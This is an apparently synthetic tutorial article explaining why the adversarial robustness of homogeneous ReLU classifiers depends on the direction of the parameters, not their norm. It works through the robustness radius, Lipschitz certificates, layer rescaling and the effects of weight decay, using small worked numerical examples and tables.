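# Scale invariance in homogeneous neural networks: why adversarial robustness depends on the direction of the weights and not on their norm

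## Classifiers, weight norms and adversarial perturbations

A neural network classifier computes one or more numbers from an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and uses them to predict a class. In many common networks, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes the size of the outputs but not the predicted class, a property called scale invariance. Because this holds for every input, the borders between the classes do not move, and the distance from any given image to the nearest border stays the same. That distance is a standard measure of adversarial robustness because it is how much an attacker must change the input to cause a wrong prediction.

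In such networks, a classifier's robustness depends on the proportions between the weights and not on their overall size. The proof takes a line or two, but the result seems at odds with a large body of theory in which the size of the weights is the central quantity.

### Networks, parameters and directions

A network maps an input x to an output f(θ; x), where the vector θ contains every number that training adjusts. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the output is a single number whose sign is the predicted class. With more classes, the network has one output per class, and the predicted class is the one with the largest output.

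Most of the networks in this literature use ReLU neurons. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function σ(z) = max{0, z}, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with one hidden layer of k such neurons computes

f(θ; x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₖσ(wₖ·x + bₖ).

Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the input coordinates, adds a constant (its bias, b) and applies ReLU. The output layer takes a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, with weights v. Deeper networks have several layers of these neurons, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next.

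The parameter norm ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of θ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The parameter direction θ/‖θ‖ is θ rescaled to length 1. Every nonzero θ is the product of its norm and its direction.

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a network small enough to check by hand. Its input is a single number, it has two neurons, and its output weights stay at +1 and −1:

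f(θ; x) = σ(w₁x + b₁) − σ(w₂x + b₂), with θ = (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂).

At θ = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) the parameter norm is √(4 × 0.25) = 1, so normalizing θ leaves it unchanged. For x between −1 and 1, both neurons are active and the output simplifies to x. Outside this interval, the output still has the same sign as x. So the network predicts +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs where the prediction flips, which here is the single point 0.

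### Adversarial perturbations and the robustness radius

In 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that image classifiers with good test accuracy fail on altered images that a person can hardly tell from the originals. They took an image x and a wrong label, and searched for the shortest vector r such that the classifier assigns the wrong label to x + r while every pixel stays within its permitted range. They could solve this problem only approximately, but for every network and every sample they studied, they found a very close image that the network misclassified. For the image classifier AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, on pixel values between 0 and 1. They named the altered images adversarial examples, and the change r is called an adversarial perturbation.

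The smallest change that works gives one number per input. For an input x with true label y, the robustness radius is

r(θ; x, y) = inf { ‖δ‖ : sign f(θ; x + δ) ≠ y }.

With several classes, the condition on the sign becomes the condition that the largest output belongs to a class other than y. Smorodinsky and colleagues use this formula and take its smallest value over the training set. Their training set has two points, −1 with label −1 and +1 with label +1. A boundary at 0 gives both points a radius of 1. No other single threshold gives a larger minimum radius, because moving the boundary brings it closer to one of the points.

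*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines the radius slightly differently, as the size of the smallest change that alters the network's own prediction, regardless of the true label. The two definitions agree on correctly classified inputs. On a misclassified input, the radius as defined above is zero because the prediction is already wrong, while the DeepFool radius is usually positive.

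Any statement about the size of δ must specify the norm. The Euclidean norm measures the overall length of the change, and the maximum norm (written ℓ∞) measures the largest change to any one coordinate. Benchmarks often fix a size ε and report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that no perturbation of size ε or less can push into another class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that an ordinarily trained image network had 94.78% accuracy on clean images but 0% robust accuracy when each pixel value could change by at most 8/255. They write that networks remain nowhere near as robust as human vision more than a decade after the discovery of adversarial examples.

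An image has too many dimensions for anyone to search its whole neighbourhood, so these figures come from attacks, which are algorithms that search for a perturbation that works. A successful attack shows that the radius is no larger than the perturbation it found, but a failed attack shows little. The estimate can depend heavily on the choice of attack, even though the network's true radius at each image stays the same. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that, on the image classifier GoogLeNet, their own iterative method needed perturbations averaging 0.19% of the length of the input, while the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), needed 4.7%.

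### A linear classifier, worked through

For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x, the radius is exactly |w·x|/‖w‖. Take w = (3, 4) and the input x = (2, 1) with label +1. The output is 3·2 + 4·1 = 10, and the norm of w is √(9 + 16) = 5. The decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0. The shortest path from x to this line is perpendicular to it, in the direction opposite to w, and each unit of distance along that path lowers the output by 5. The output therefore reaches zero after a distance of 10/5 = 2, which is the radius.

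For the general case, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write the shortest perturbation as −(f(x)/‖w‖²)w, and its length is |f(x)|/‖w‖. In this example, the perturbation is (−1.2, −1.6), which moves the input to (0.8, −0.6), where 3·0.8 − 4·0.6 = 0.

Multiplying the weights by ten gives w = (30, 40). The output at the same input is then 100 and the norm is 50, so the distance is still 100/50 = 2. The perturbation is also the same vector, (−1.2, −1.6), so the classifier is exactly as robust as before.

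A tenfold change in the norm did not affect the distance, but turning the weight vector does. With w = (0, 5), the norm is 5, as it was at the start, and the classifier still labels (2, 1) correctly. The output is now 5, so the distance is 5/5 = 1, half its original value.

Scaling up the weights does not shrink the radius |f(x)|/‖w‖, even though the norm is in the denominator, because the output grows by the same factor. For example, the input (0.2, 0.1) has an output of 1 under w = (3, 4) and 10 under w = (30, 40), so its distance from the boundary is 1/5 = 10/50 = 0.2 in both cases. A larger norm would mean a smaller radius only if the output stayed fixed, and getting the same output under the larger weights requires a different input.

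With biases, the distance to the boundary stays the same if the weights and biases are scaled together. With w = (3, 4) and a bias of −5, the output at (2, 1) is 5 and the distance is 5/5 = 1. Multiplying the weights and bias by ten gives 50/50 = 1. Multiplying only the weights by ten moves the boundary, and the distance becomes 95/50 = 1.9. The parameter vector θ therefore includes the biases, so that scaling only some of the parameters counts as a change in its direction.

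### Training

The output margin q of a labelled example is y·f(θ; x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. With several classes, it is the correct class's output minus the largest other output. Training lowers a loss, a penalty that shrinks as the output margins grow. The two losses that matter most here are the exponential loss e^(−q) and the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−q)). They fall from 1 and about 0.69 respectively at q = 0 to about 0.000045 at q = 10, but stay positive at every finite margin.

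The training loss ℒ(θ) is the loss summed or averaged over the training set. Gradient descent repeats the step θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇ℒ(θ(t)), where η is the step size, or learning rate. Each step moves θ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each step from a few examples. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, given by the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇ℒ(θ). (ReLU has a kink at zero, where a generalized gradient replaces the ordinary one.) Many theorems concern gradient flow because it is often easier to analyse than gradient descent (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*).

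Weight decay adds a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. Under plain gradient descent this shrinks every parameter by the fraction ηλ at each step, on top of the usual move. Practitioners use it from image classifiers to large language models, as D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) note in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*

Even without such a penalty, a training method tends to pick some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. This tendency is called implicit bias. Modern networks often have far more parameters than training examples, so many parameter vectors fit the training data perfectly. Most of these vectors do badly on new data, but gradient methods tend to end at ones that do well. Research on implicit bias is still active. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) compares the solution that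 gradient descent finds on a regression problem with the solution of smallest Euclidean norm, and *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies two optimizers that practitioners use in place of plain gradient descent.

### Why the norm seems to matter

Weight norms entered this subject as a possible explanation of generalization, meaning performance on new data. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014, *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*) trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of increasing width on images of handwritten digits and on small colour photographs, with no explicit penalty. On the digits, 32 neurons were enough to fit the training set without error. The test error kept falling as more neurons were added, although the classical account predicts overfitting. Something other than the number of weights was limiting the complexity of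 the result, and they conjectured that perhaps "the optimization is implicitly biasing us toward low-norm models". They said that they did not know what the hidden notion of complexity was.

The conjecture had good precedents. In *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (2015), the same three researchers recall that for linear predictors with bounded data, the norm of the weights can bound the capacity of the class (roughly, how rich a set of functions it contains) regardless of the number of weights. But there is also evidence against inferring much from the norm of a trained network. D'Angelo and colleagues trained an image classifier several times with the same weight decay and different learning rates. Runs that ended with the same parameter norm and training loss had different test errors.

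In an early experiment, Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear classifiers on handwritten digits with weight decay of 0.0001, 0.01 and 1. The average distortion needed to make each classifier fail on the whole training set rose with the decay, from 0.062 to 0.1 to 0.14. Stronger decay presumably made the weights smaller, but a difference in norm cannot account for the gain in robustness. Shrinking all the parameters of a linear classifier in proportion doesn't change its predictions, so it doesn't change its test error either. The test error in the experiment rose from 7.4% to 9.4% to 20%, so the parameters of the three classifiers must have differed in direction.

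Goodfellow and colleagues provide a subtler example. They explain adversarial examples by the way small changes add up in high dimensions. If a linear classifier has n weights of average magnitude m, an attacker who shifts each input coordinate by ε in the worst direction changes the output by εmn. With many coordinates the sum is large even when ε is tiny. A logistic regression model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error went to 99% error at ε = 0.25, on digits that people can still read. The expression εmn grows with m, and a reader might take this to mean that smaller weights would have protected the model. They would not have. The output w·x that the attacker has to overcome is proportional to m as well, so halving every weight halves the attack and the defence together. (A bias has to shrink along with them.)

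In the linear case, the weight norm by itself gives no information about robustness, even though researchers use weight norms to explain which solution training finds and how well that solution behaves. The same is true of homogeneous networks, a much wider class in which multiplying the parameters θ by a positive number α multiplies every output by a fixed power of α. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, noted that only the direction of the parameters matters for prediction in these networks, as in linear models. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, state explicitly that the robustness of a homogeneous network depends only on θ/‖θ‖. In the setting they study, the parameter norm grows without limit during training, so they could prove something about the trained network's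 robustness only by looking at the direction the parameters approach.

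## Positive homogeneity and why scaling the weights leaves robustness unchanged

The dependence on direction follows from a property called positive homogeneity. A network is positively homogeneous of order L in its parameters if

f(αθ; x) = α^L f(θ; x)

for every positive number α, every parameter vector θ and every input x. The order L is a positive number that depends on the architecture. In a network of order 3, doubling all the parameters multiplies every output by 2³ = 8, on every input at once.

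The definition covers only positive α because a negative factor can't be moved outside ReLU. For example, σ(−2) is 0, while −σ(2) is −2. The same definition applies to any other quantity computed from θ. A quantity of order 0 doesn't change under scaling, and *Robust Training of Neural Networks Using Scale Invariant Architectures* (2022) uses the term "scale invariant" for this case. In a homogeneous network, the outputs have order L, while the predicted class and the robustness radius have order 0.

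### Deriving the property layer by layer

For any positive α, max{0, αz} = α·max{0, z}. A positive factor therefore passes through a ReLU neuron unchanged. Now take a network with L layers and no biases,

f(θ; x) = W_L σ(W_{L−1} σ(… σ(W₁x))),

where each W is a matrix of weights and σ acts on each entry separately. Replace every matrix W by αW and follow the input upwards. The first layer computes αW₁x, and after ReLU this is ασ(W₁x). The second layer multiplies that by αW₂, which gives α²W₂σ(W₁x), and ReLU lets the factor α² through. Every further layer contributes one more α, so the output carries the factor α^L.

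Consider a three-layer network with one neuron per layer and weights 1, 3 and 0.5. For an input of 2, the layers output 2, 6 and 3. Doubling the weights to 2, 6 and 1 changes these outputs to 4, 24 and 24, so the final output is 8 times as large.

The derivation requires a layer to be linear in its weights, and any operation applied afterwards to scale its output by the same positive factor as its input. A convolution meets the first condition because it is a matrix multiplication in which the same few weights appear many times. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, meets the second. So do max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch of an image, and average pooling, as *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) notes. Pooling has no weights to scale, so it passes the factor on unchanged.

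Biases in the first layer preserve homogeneity, because αw·x + αb = α(w·x + b). In the second layer, scaling the parameters by α multiplies the weighted sum by α² but the bias only by α, so their sum doesn't scale by a single power of α. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, list biases among the components that homogeneity rules out, together with skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers. They don't make an exception for the first layer, but Lyu and Li use one in their experiments. Lyu and Li took a standard convolutional network for handwritten digits and removed every bias except those in the first layer, which made the outputs homogeneous in the parameters.

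### Counting the order

Lyu and Li's digit network has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, so its order is 4, and doubling every parameter multiplies its outputs by 16. They also studied a larger image classifier, a modified VGGNet-16 with thirteen convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, so its order is 14. Doubling every parameter in this network multiplies its outputs by 16,384, and increasing every parameter by 10% nearly quadruples them.

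The order depends on which parameters θ contains. A two-layer ReLU network has order 2 if training adjusts both layers, as in the case Vardi and colleagues study. In the two-neuron network of Smorodinsky and colleagues, the output weights are fixed and not part of θ, so the order is 1. Fixing a layer of weights lowers the order by one but keeps the network homogeneous. Fixing the hidden biases at nonzero values would make the network non-homogeneous, because σ(αw·x + b) is not a multiple of σ(w·x + b).

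The order of homogeneity also depends on the activation function. For one of their illustrations, Ji and Telgarsky trained a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden neurons and the squared ReLU, σ(z)². Squaring turns a factor α into α², so the hidden layer contributes 2 to the order and the output layer contributes 1, which makes the order 3 even though the network has only two layers.

Many networks have a stronger property, which Lyu and Li call multi-homogeneity. The output is homogeneous in each layer's weights separately, and each layer has its own order. Multiplying the layers of a bias-free convolutional network by different positive numbers c₁, …, c_L multiplies the output by c₁·…·c_L. Setting all of them to α gives α^L again. Multiplying one layer by c and another by 1/c changes the direction of the parameters but leaves the function the same. So the direction determines the classifier,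 but different directions can give the same classifier.

### Scaling the input is a different operation

A bias-free ReLU network is also homogeneous in its input: f(θ; cx) = c·f(θ; x) for positive c. The order is 1 at any depth, because the factor c enters only once, at the input, and each layer passes it on. Peleg and Hein (2024) state in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that such a network is homogeneous of order 1 in the weights of each layer and also of order 1 in the input.

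Scaling the input, unlike scaling the parameters, changes the radius in proportion. Suppose a bias-free network assigns an image to some class. Halving all the pixel values halves all the outputs, so the network assigns the dimmer image to the same class. The radius also halves, because a perturbation δ flips the prediction at x exactly when δ/2 flips it at x/2. (This assumes that the perturbed input may lie anywhere and not just within a permitted pixel range.) For the linear classifier with w = (3, 4), the radius was 2 at the input (2, 1) and 0.2 at (0.2, 0.1).

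First-layer biases break homogeneity in the input but not in the parameters, as Lyu and Li mention about their digit network. The earlier linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and bias −5 shows why. Its output at (2, 1) is 5. Scaling that input to 40% of its size gives (0.8, 0.4), where the output is 2.4 + 1.6 − 5 = −1, so the prediction changes. Multiplying w and the bias by ten changes neither prediction.

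Some results about robustness require homogeneity in the input, which biases break. To handle this, *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) pairs the network at each input with a function that is homogeneous of order 1 in the input and has the same value at that point. Because W(cx) + cb = c(Wx + b), a ReLU network with biases in every layer is homogeneous of order 1 in its inputs and biases jointly when the weights are fixed. The invariance of robustness under weight scaling requires homogeneity only in the parameters.

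### The proof

Take a homogeneous network and compare its behaviour at θ and at αθ, for some positive α.

Homogeneity gives f(αθ; x′) = α^L f(θ; x′) for every input x′. The proof needs this equation to hold everywhere, not just on the training examples, because an attacker can move an input to any nearby point.

Since α^L is positive, multiplying an output by it keeps the output's sign. With two classes, both parameter vectors therefore give x′ the same label. With more classes, all the outputs are multiplied by the same factor, so whichever output was largest at θ is still largest at αθ, and any ties remain.

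Since the predictions agree at every point, the two parameter vectors divide the input space into the same regions. If D(θ) is the set of inputs to which the network with parameters θ assigns the label y, then D(αθ) = D(θ).

The robustness radius r(θ; x, y) at a labelled example (x, y) is the size of the smallest perturbation δ for which x + δ lies outside D(θ). It depends on the parameters only through D(θ), which scaling doesn't affect, so r(αθ; x, y) = r(θ; x, y). Setting α = 1/‖θ‖ gives r(θ; x, y) = r(θ/‖θ‖; x, y), so the radius depends only on the direction of θ.

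The norm in ‖δ‖ measures a change to the input and is unrelated to the norm of the parameters. The proof uses no property of the input norm, so the conclusion holds for Euclidean, ℓ∞ and any other norm. It also holds if the attacker must stay within the permitted pixel range or may only rotate the image. Robust accuracy at every ε is the same for θ and αθ, and a perturbation that fools one network fools the other. An attack algorithm may still find such a perturbation for one network and miss it for the other, because the loss and its gradients change with the weight norm.

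Only the first step of the argument depends on homogeneity, which guarantees that scaling the weights multiplies all the outputs by the same positive number. The rest holds for classifiers in general, because dividing all the outputs by a positive constant doesn't change the decision boundary, the accuracy or the robustness to attack. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) use this fact for networks of any kind in *Pay attention to your loss*.

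The proof also assumes that the sign of the output, or the largest of several outputs, determines the class. It fails for a rule with a fixed nonzero threshold. Suppose a network's output is x for inputs between −1 and 1, and a user predicts +1 only when the output exceeds 0.5. The boundary is then at x = 0.5. If the weights grow until the output is 10x, the boundary moves to x = 0.05, because the threshold acts like an output bias that wasn't scaled with the weights.

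Peleg and Hein's experiments illustrate the invariance. They drew random weights for a small bias-free convolutional network, LeNet, and kept only the draws that classified 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7 correctly, until they had 2,000 networks. They did this with weights drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] and again with weights from [−0.2, 0.2]. Dividing a draw from the wider range by 5 gives a draw from the narrower one, so the two procedures should produce the same mixture of classifiers, and the test accuracies were similar. The scale of the starting weights did, however, affect the results of stochastic gradient descent. Starting from the wider range, it reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, close to the 82.8% of the random networks, but from better-scaled weights it reached 96.3%. Peleg and Hein attribute the difference to small gradients. They explain that large weights produce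 a low loss as soon as the training images are classified correctly, and training then practically stops.

### Certificates: margin divided by Lipschitz constant

Computing the exact radius of a deep network is hard, so researchers often use a certificate instead, which is a provable lower bound on the radius. The most common method divides the output margin by the network's Lipschitz constant K, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. Scaling down all the weights of a homogeneous network by the same factor makes K smaller, but it shrinks the margin in the same proportion, so the certificate doesn't change.

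For two classes the argument takes one line. Let x be an input and z any point on the decision boundary, where the output is zero. Then

|f(θ; x)| = |f(θ; x) − f(θ; z)| ≤ K‖x − z‖,

so the distance from x to the boundary is at least |f(θ; x)|/K. Peleg and Hein choose this ratio to compare networks precisely because scaling has no effect on it. Multiplying θ by α multiplies the function x ↦ f(θ; x) by α^L. Every difference between two outputs grows by α^L, and so does the largest ratio of an output difference to an input distance, which is K. The certificate becomes α^L|f(θ; x)|/(α^L K), and the factors cancel.

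With several classes, the output is a vector, and an attacker has to close the gap m between the largest output and the runner-up. A perturbation of Euclidean length s moves the output vector by at most Ks. This closes the gap by at most √2·Ks, which happens when the largest output falls by Ks/√2 and the runner-up rises by the same amount. No perturbation shorter than m/(√2K) can therefore change the prediction. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proves this bound. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives it for every ℓp norm, with 2^(1/q) in place of √2, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the maximum norm the factor is 2, since each of the two outputs can then move by the full Ks.

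Suppose a two-layer network with both layers in θ has outputs 7, 4 and 1 at some image, and K = 2. The gap between the two largest outputs is 3, so the certificate is 3/(2√2), about 1.06. Multiplying all the parameters by ten gives outputs of 700, 400 and 100 and K = 200. The certificate is then 300/(200√2), which is still about 1.06.

Scaling down the weights doesn't make a homogeneous network more robust, although a common argument suggests that it does. The Lipschitz constant K of a ReLU network is at most the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices, where the spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. Small weights therefore force K to be small, and a function with a small K can't react strongly to a small change in its input. But the output margin shrinks by the same factor as K. Béthune and colleagues conclude more generally that any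 network g with Lipschitz constant K has a counterpart g/K with Lipschitz constant 1, the same decision boundary and the same robustness. In a homogeneous network, multiplying the weights by α = K^(−1/L) produces this counterpart. For a bias-free network of four layers with K = 10,000, this means dividing every weight by ten.

So K alone, like the weight norm, doesn't measure robustness. Fixing K at 1 is still useful because it puts the output margin in units of input distance. Enlarging a network's certificates then requires changing the direction of its weights, not just scaling up its outputs. Brau and colleagues describe certifiable training as building networks whose K is known and training them to have large margins.

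The certificate is only a lower bound on the radius, because K is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space and the function may be flatter between a given input and the boundary. For deep networks, K is also hard to compute. The product of spectral norms is a safe substitute but is usually far too large. Peleg and Hein instead used the largest gradient over their training and test images. This can't exceed K, so, as they acknowledge, the resulting ratio is not a guaranteed bound. Both substitutes scale by α^L, so the loose certificate and the estimate also stay the same when the weights are scaled.

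### The two-neuron network at several scales

The network σ(w₁x + b₁) − σ(w₂x + b₂) of Smorodinsky and colleagues, with its training points −1 and +1, makes all of these quantities easy to compute exactly. Where both neurons are active, the output is (w₁ − w₂)x + (b₁ − b₂), which is zero at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

Multiplying θ by α multiplies the numerator and the denominator by α, so x* stays where it is.

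At θ = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) the formula gives x* = 0, and both training points have radius 1. Multiplying θ by ten gives (5, 5, −5, 5). The neurons still switch on and off at −1 and +1, and between those inputs the output is 10x instead of x. The outputs at the training points change from −1 and 1 to −10 and 10, but the boundary stays at 0 and both radii stay at 1.

Changing the direction of the weights can change the smallest radius. At θ = (0.5, 0.5, −1, 1), which has norm √2.5 ≈ 1.58, the output between −1 and 1 is 1.5x − 0.5, so the boundary is at x* = 1/3. Both training points are still on the correct side, but +1 is only 2/3 away from the boundary, while −1 is 4/3 away. The smallest radius has dropped from 1 to 2/3.

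Dividing the weights (0.5, 0.5, −1, 1) by ten reduces their norm to about 0.158 and leaves the smallest radius at 2/3. This network then has both a smaller norm and a smaller radius than the network whose boundary is at 0, which has norm 1. Before the scaling, the network with the smaller norm had the larger radius, so comparing only the unscaled networks could seem to support the idea that small weights are robust.

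| θ = (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂) | Parameter norm | Outputs at −1 and +1 | Lipschitz constant | Boundary | Smallest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 1 | −1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (5, 5, −5, 5) | 10 | −10 and 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, −1, 1) | 1.58 | −2 and 1 | 1.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| (0.05, 0.05, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.158 | −0.2 and 0.1 | 0.15 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The raw output margin is also a poor guide to robustness. Its smallest value over the two training points is 1 at both (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, −1, 1), although the radii differ. The Lipschitz constant is no better, since it is lowest in the last row, where the radius is smallest.

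Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant gives the exact distance to the boundary at the training points. At +1, the ratio is 1/1 = 10/10 = 1 when the boundary is at 0, and 1/1.5 = 0.1/0.15 = 2/3 when the boundary is at 1/3. The certificate is exact at these points because the output has its steepest slope all the way from each of them to the boundary. It is not exact farther out. At (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), the slope beyond x = 1 is only 0.5, so the output and the certificate at x = 3 are both 2, but the boundary is 3 away.

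The product of spectral norms gives a slightly weaker certificate. For (0.5, 0.5, −1, 1), the hidden weights (0.5, −1) have length 1.118 and the output weights (1, −1) have length 1.414. Their product is 1.58, slightly above the true constant of 1.5, so the certificate at +1 falls from 0.667 to 0.632. Dividing θ by ten divides both the product and the output by ten, so the certificate stays at 0.632.

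Treating the output weights as parameters too would raise the order to 2. Multiplying all the parameters by 10 would then multiply the outputs by 100, but the boundary would still not move. Multiplying by a negative factor, however, can change the predictions. For example, multiplying the parameters in the top row by −1 gives (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), for which the output is 0 everywhere between −1 and 1 and has the wrong sign outside that interval.

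### Why the norm cannot rank networks

Calculus gives another view of the same fact. Differentiating f(αθ; x) = α^L f(θ; x) with respect to α and setting α = 1 yields Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions,

∇f(θ; x)·θ = L·f(θ; x),

where the gradient is taken with respect to θ. Stretching θ therefore changes an output at a rate proportional to that output. A quantity of order 0 has L = 0 on the right-hand side, so its gradient, where it exists, is perpendicular to θ. The boundary x* is such a quantity. At (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) its gradient is (0, −1, 0, 1), and the product with θ is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Raising b₂ from 0.5 to 0.6 turns θ slightly and moves the boundary from 0 to 0.1. Moving θ straight outwards or inwards leaves the boundary in place.

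Rescaling the weights can produce the table's reversal for any two homogeneous networks. If network A is more robust than network B, rescaling can give either network the larger norm without changing either radius. An architecture can therefore attain each of its possible radii at any positive parameter norm.

Because rescaling the weights leaves the radius unchanged, the norm alone cannot give an informative bound on it. Suppose that r(θ; x, y) ≥ g(‖θ‖) held for all nonzero parameter vectors of a homogeneous architecture. Every direction contains vectors of every positive norm, all with the same radius, so g could never exceed the radius in the worst direction. If some direction misclassifies x, that radius is 0 and the bound is trivial. Similarly, an upper bound that depends only on the norm can never fall below the radius in the best direction. A bound that involves the norm can be informative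 only if it also involves something that scales with the norm, such as the output margin, or if it covers only some parameter vectors, such as those that a particular training method reaches.

Norm and robustness may still be correlated across a collection of trained networks, because changing the training procedure can change both the norm and the direction of the parameters. Dividing each network's parameters by their norm gives every network norm 1 but preserves all the differences in robustness, so differences in norm can't explain them.

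## Rescaling between layers: different directions, the same classifier

The direction of a homogeneous network's parameters determines its robustness, but changing the direction doesn't always change the robustness, because two different directions can give exactly the same function.

Rescaling between layers produces many such pairs in ReLU networks. Suppose we multiply a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c. The neuron's output is multiplied by c, but the division cancels this factor in the next layer, so the network computes the same function. Each hidden neuron can have its own c, so 1,000 active hidden neurons give a 1,000-dimensional family of parameter vectors for a single function.

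Layer rescaling also preserves the outputs of some networks that are not homogeneous. An output bias breaks homogeneity, but rescaling a hidden neuron leaves that bias unchanged. Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, applied 200 random rescalings to trained networks with such a bias, and the outputs changed only by rounding error.

### One neuron, four directions

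The single neuron f(θ; x) = vσ(wx + b) with θ = (w, b, v) = (0.6, 0.8, 4) outputs 4 × (1.2 + 0.8) = 8 at x = 2. Its output is positive for x > −4/3 and zero otherwise, so an attacker has to move the input by at least 10/3 to make the output zero.

| c | θ = (w, b, v) | ‖θ‖² | θ/‖θ‖ | Output at x = 2 | Distance to −b/w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 4) | 17 | (0.15, 0.19, 0.97) | 8 | 10/3 |
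| 2 | (1.2, 1.6, 2) | 8 | (0.42, 0.57, 0.71) | 8 | 10/3 |
| 4 | (2.4, 3.2, 1) | 17 | (0.58, 0.78, 0.24) | 8 | 10/3 |
| 100 | (60, 80, 0.04) | about 10,000 | (0.60, 0.80, 0.00) | 8 | 10/3 |

The vectors for c = 1 and c = 4 have the same norm and point about 62 degrees apart, yet the two networks give the same output on every input. So a large angle between two parameter vectors doesn't show that the networks differ in robustness. Networks separated by a small angle can also behave differently. At c = 100 the network still computes the same function, but its direction is almost (0.6, 0.8, 0), where the output weight is zero and the network outputs 0 everywhere.

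### The smallest sum of squares

The squared norm in the table falls from 17 to 8 and then rises again. To find the minimum in general, let w stand for all of a neuron's incoming weights together with its bias, and v for its single output weight. Rescaling by c turns the neuron's share of ‖θ‖² into c²‖w‖² + v²/c². Since (c‖w‖ − |v|/c)² can't be negative,

c²‖w‖² + v²/c² ≥ 2‖w‖|v|.

The two sides are equal when c‖w‖ = |v|/c, that is, when the incoming and outgoing norms match. The right-hand side doesn't contain c because rescaling doesn't change the product ‖w‖|v|. In the example ‖w‖ = 1 and |v| = 4, so the minimum is 8, at c = 2.

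Each neuron of a two-layer network has its own c, so the minima add up. If the network has no output bias, its squared norm splits into two parts:

‖θ‖² = 2Σ‖wₖ‖|vₖ| + Σ(‖wₖ‖ − |vₖ|)².

The first sum is the same for every rescaled version of the network. The second measures how unbalanced the neurons are, and rescaling can bring it to zero. At c = 1 the two sums are 8 and 9.

*Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) traces this observation to work by Grandvalet in 1998. Neyshabur and colleagues used it in 2014 to show that weight decay on both layers is equivalent to penalizing the sum of the products ‖wₖ‖|vₖ|. Rescaling every neuron so that ‖wₖ‖ = 1 turns this penalty into the sum of the absolute output weights |vₖ|. Penalties of this kind tend to switch neurons off altogether.

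The sum of squared weights is therefore a poor measure of a function. The neuron above can have a squared norm of 8, 10,000, or any larger number. Only the smallest squared norm among all weights that produce the same function is a property of that function, and rescaling alone may not reach it. For example, adding the neurons σ(x) and −σ(x) to a network doesn't change its output, but they add 4 to the squared norm even when both are balanced.

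*Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024) defines the representation cost of a function as the smallest sum of squared weights and biases that a network of given depth needs to compute it. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) leaves the biases out of the sum, which lowers the minimum for the example neuron from 8 to 2 × 0.6 × 4 = 4.8 and changes the value of c at which the neuron is balanced.

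Even the representation cost can differ between two functions that define the same classifier. Multiplying all the parameters of a homogeneous two-layer network by ten multiplies this cost by 100 but doesn't move the decision boundary.

### The case against weight decay

In 2020, Liu, Cui and Chan argued in *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks* that weight decay penalizes the wrong quantity in homogeneous networks. It gives different penalties to networks that compute the same function, so training can lower the penalty by shifting scale between layers without making the function simpler.

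They also calculated what happens at the best possible shift. For L layers with weight matrices W₁, …, W_L, where ‖W‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, the smallest sum of squares under layer rescaling is

L(‖W₁‖²·…·‖W_L‖²)^(1/L),

and all the layers then have equal norms. Doubling the norm of one layer raises the smallest parameter norm by a factor of 2^(1/L). With two layers that is 1.41, but with sixteen it is only 1.04. Liu and colleagues concluded that deep networks can become more complex at almost no cost in weight decay.

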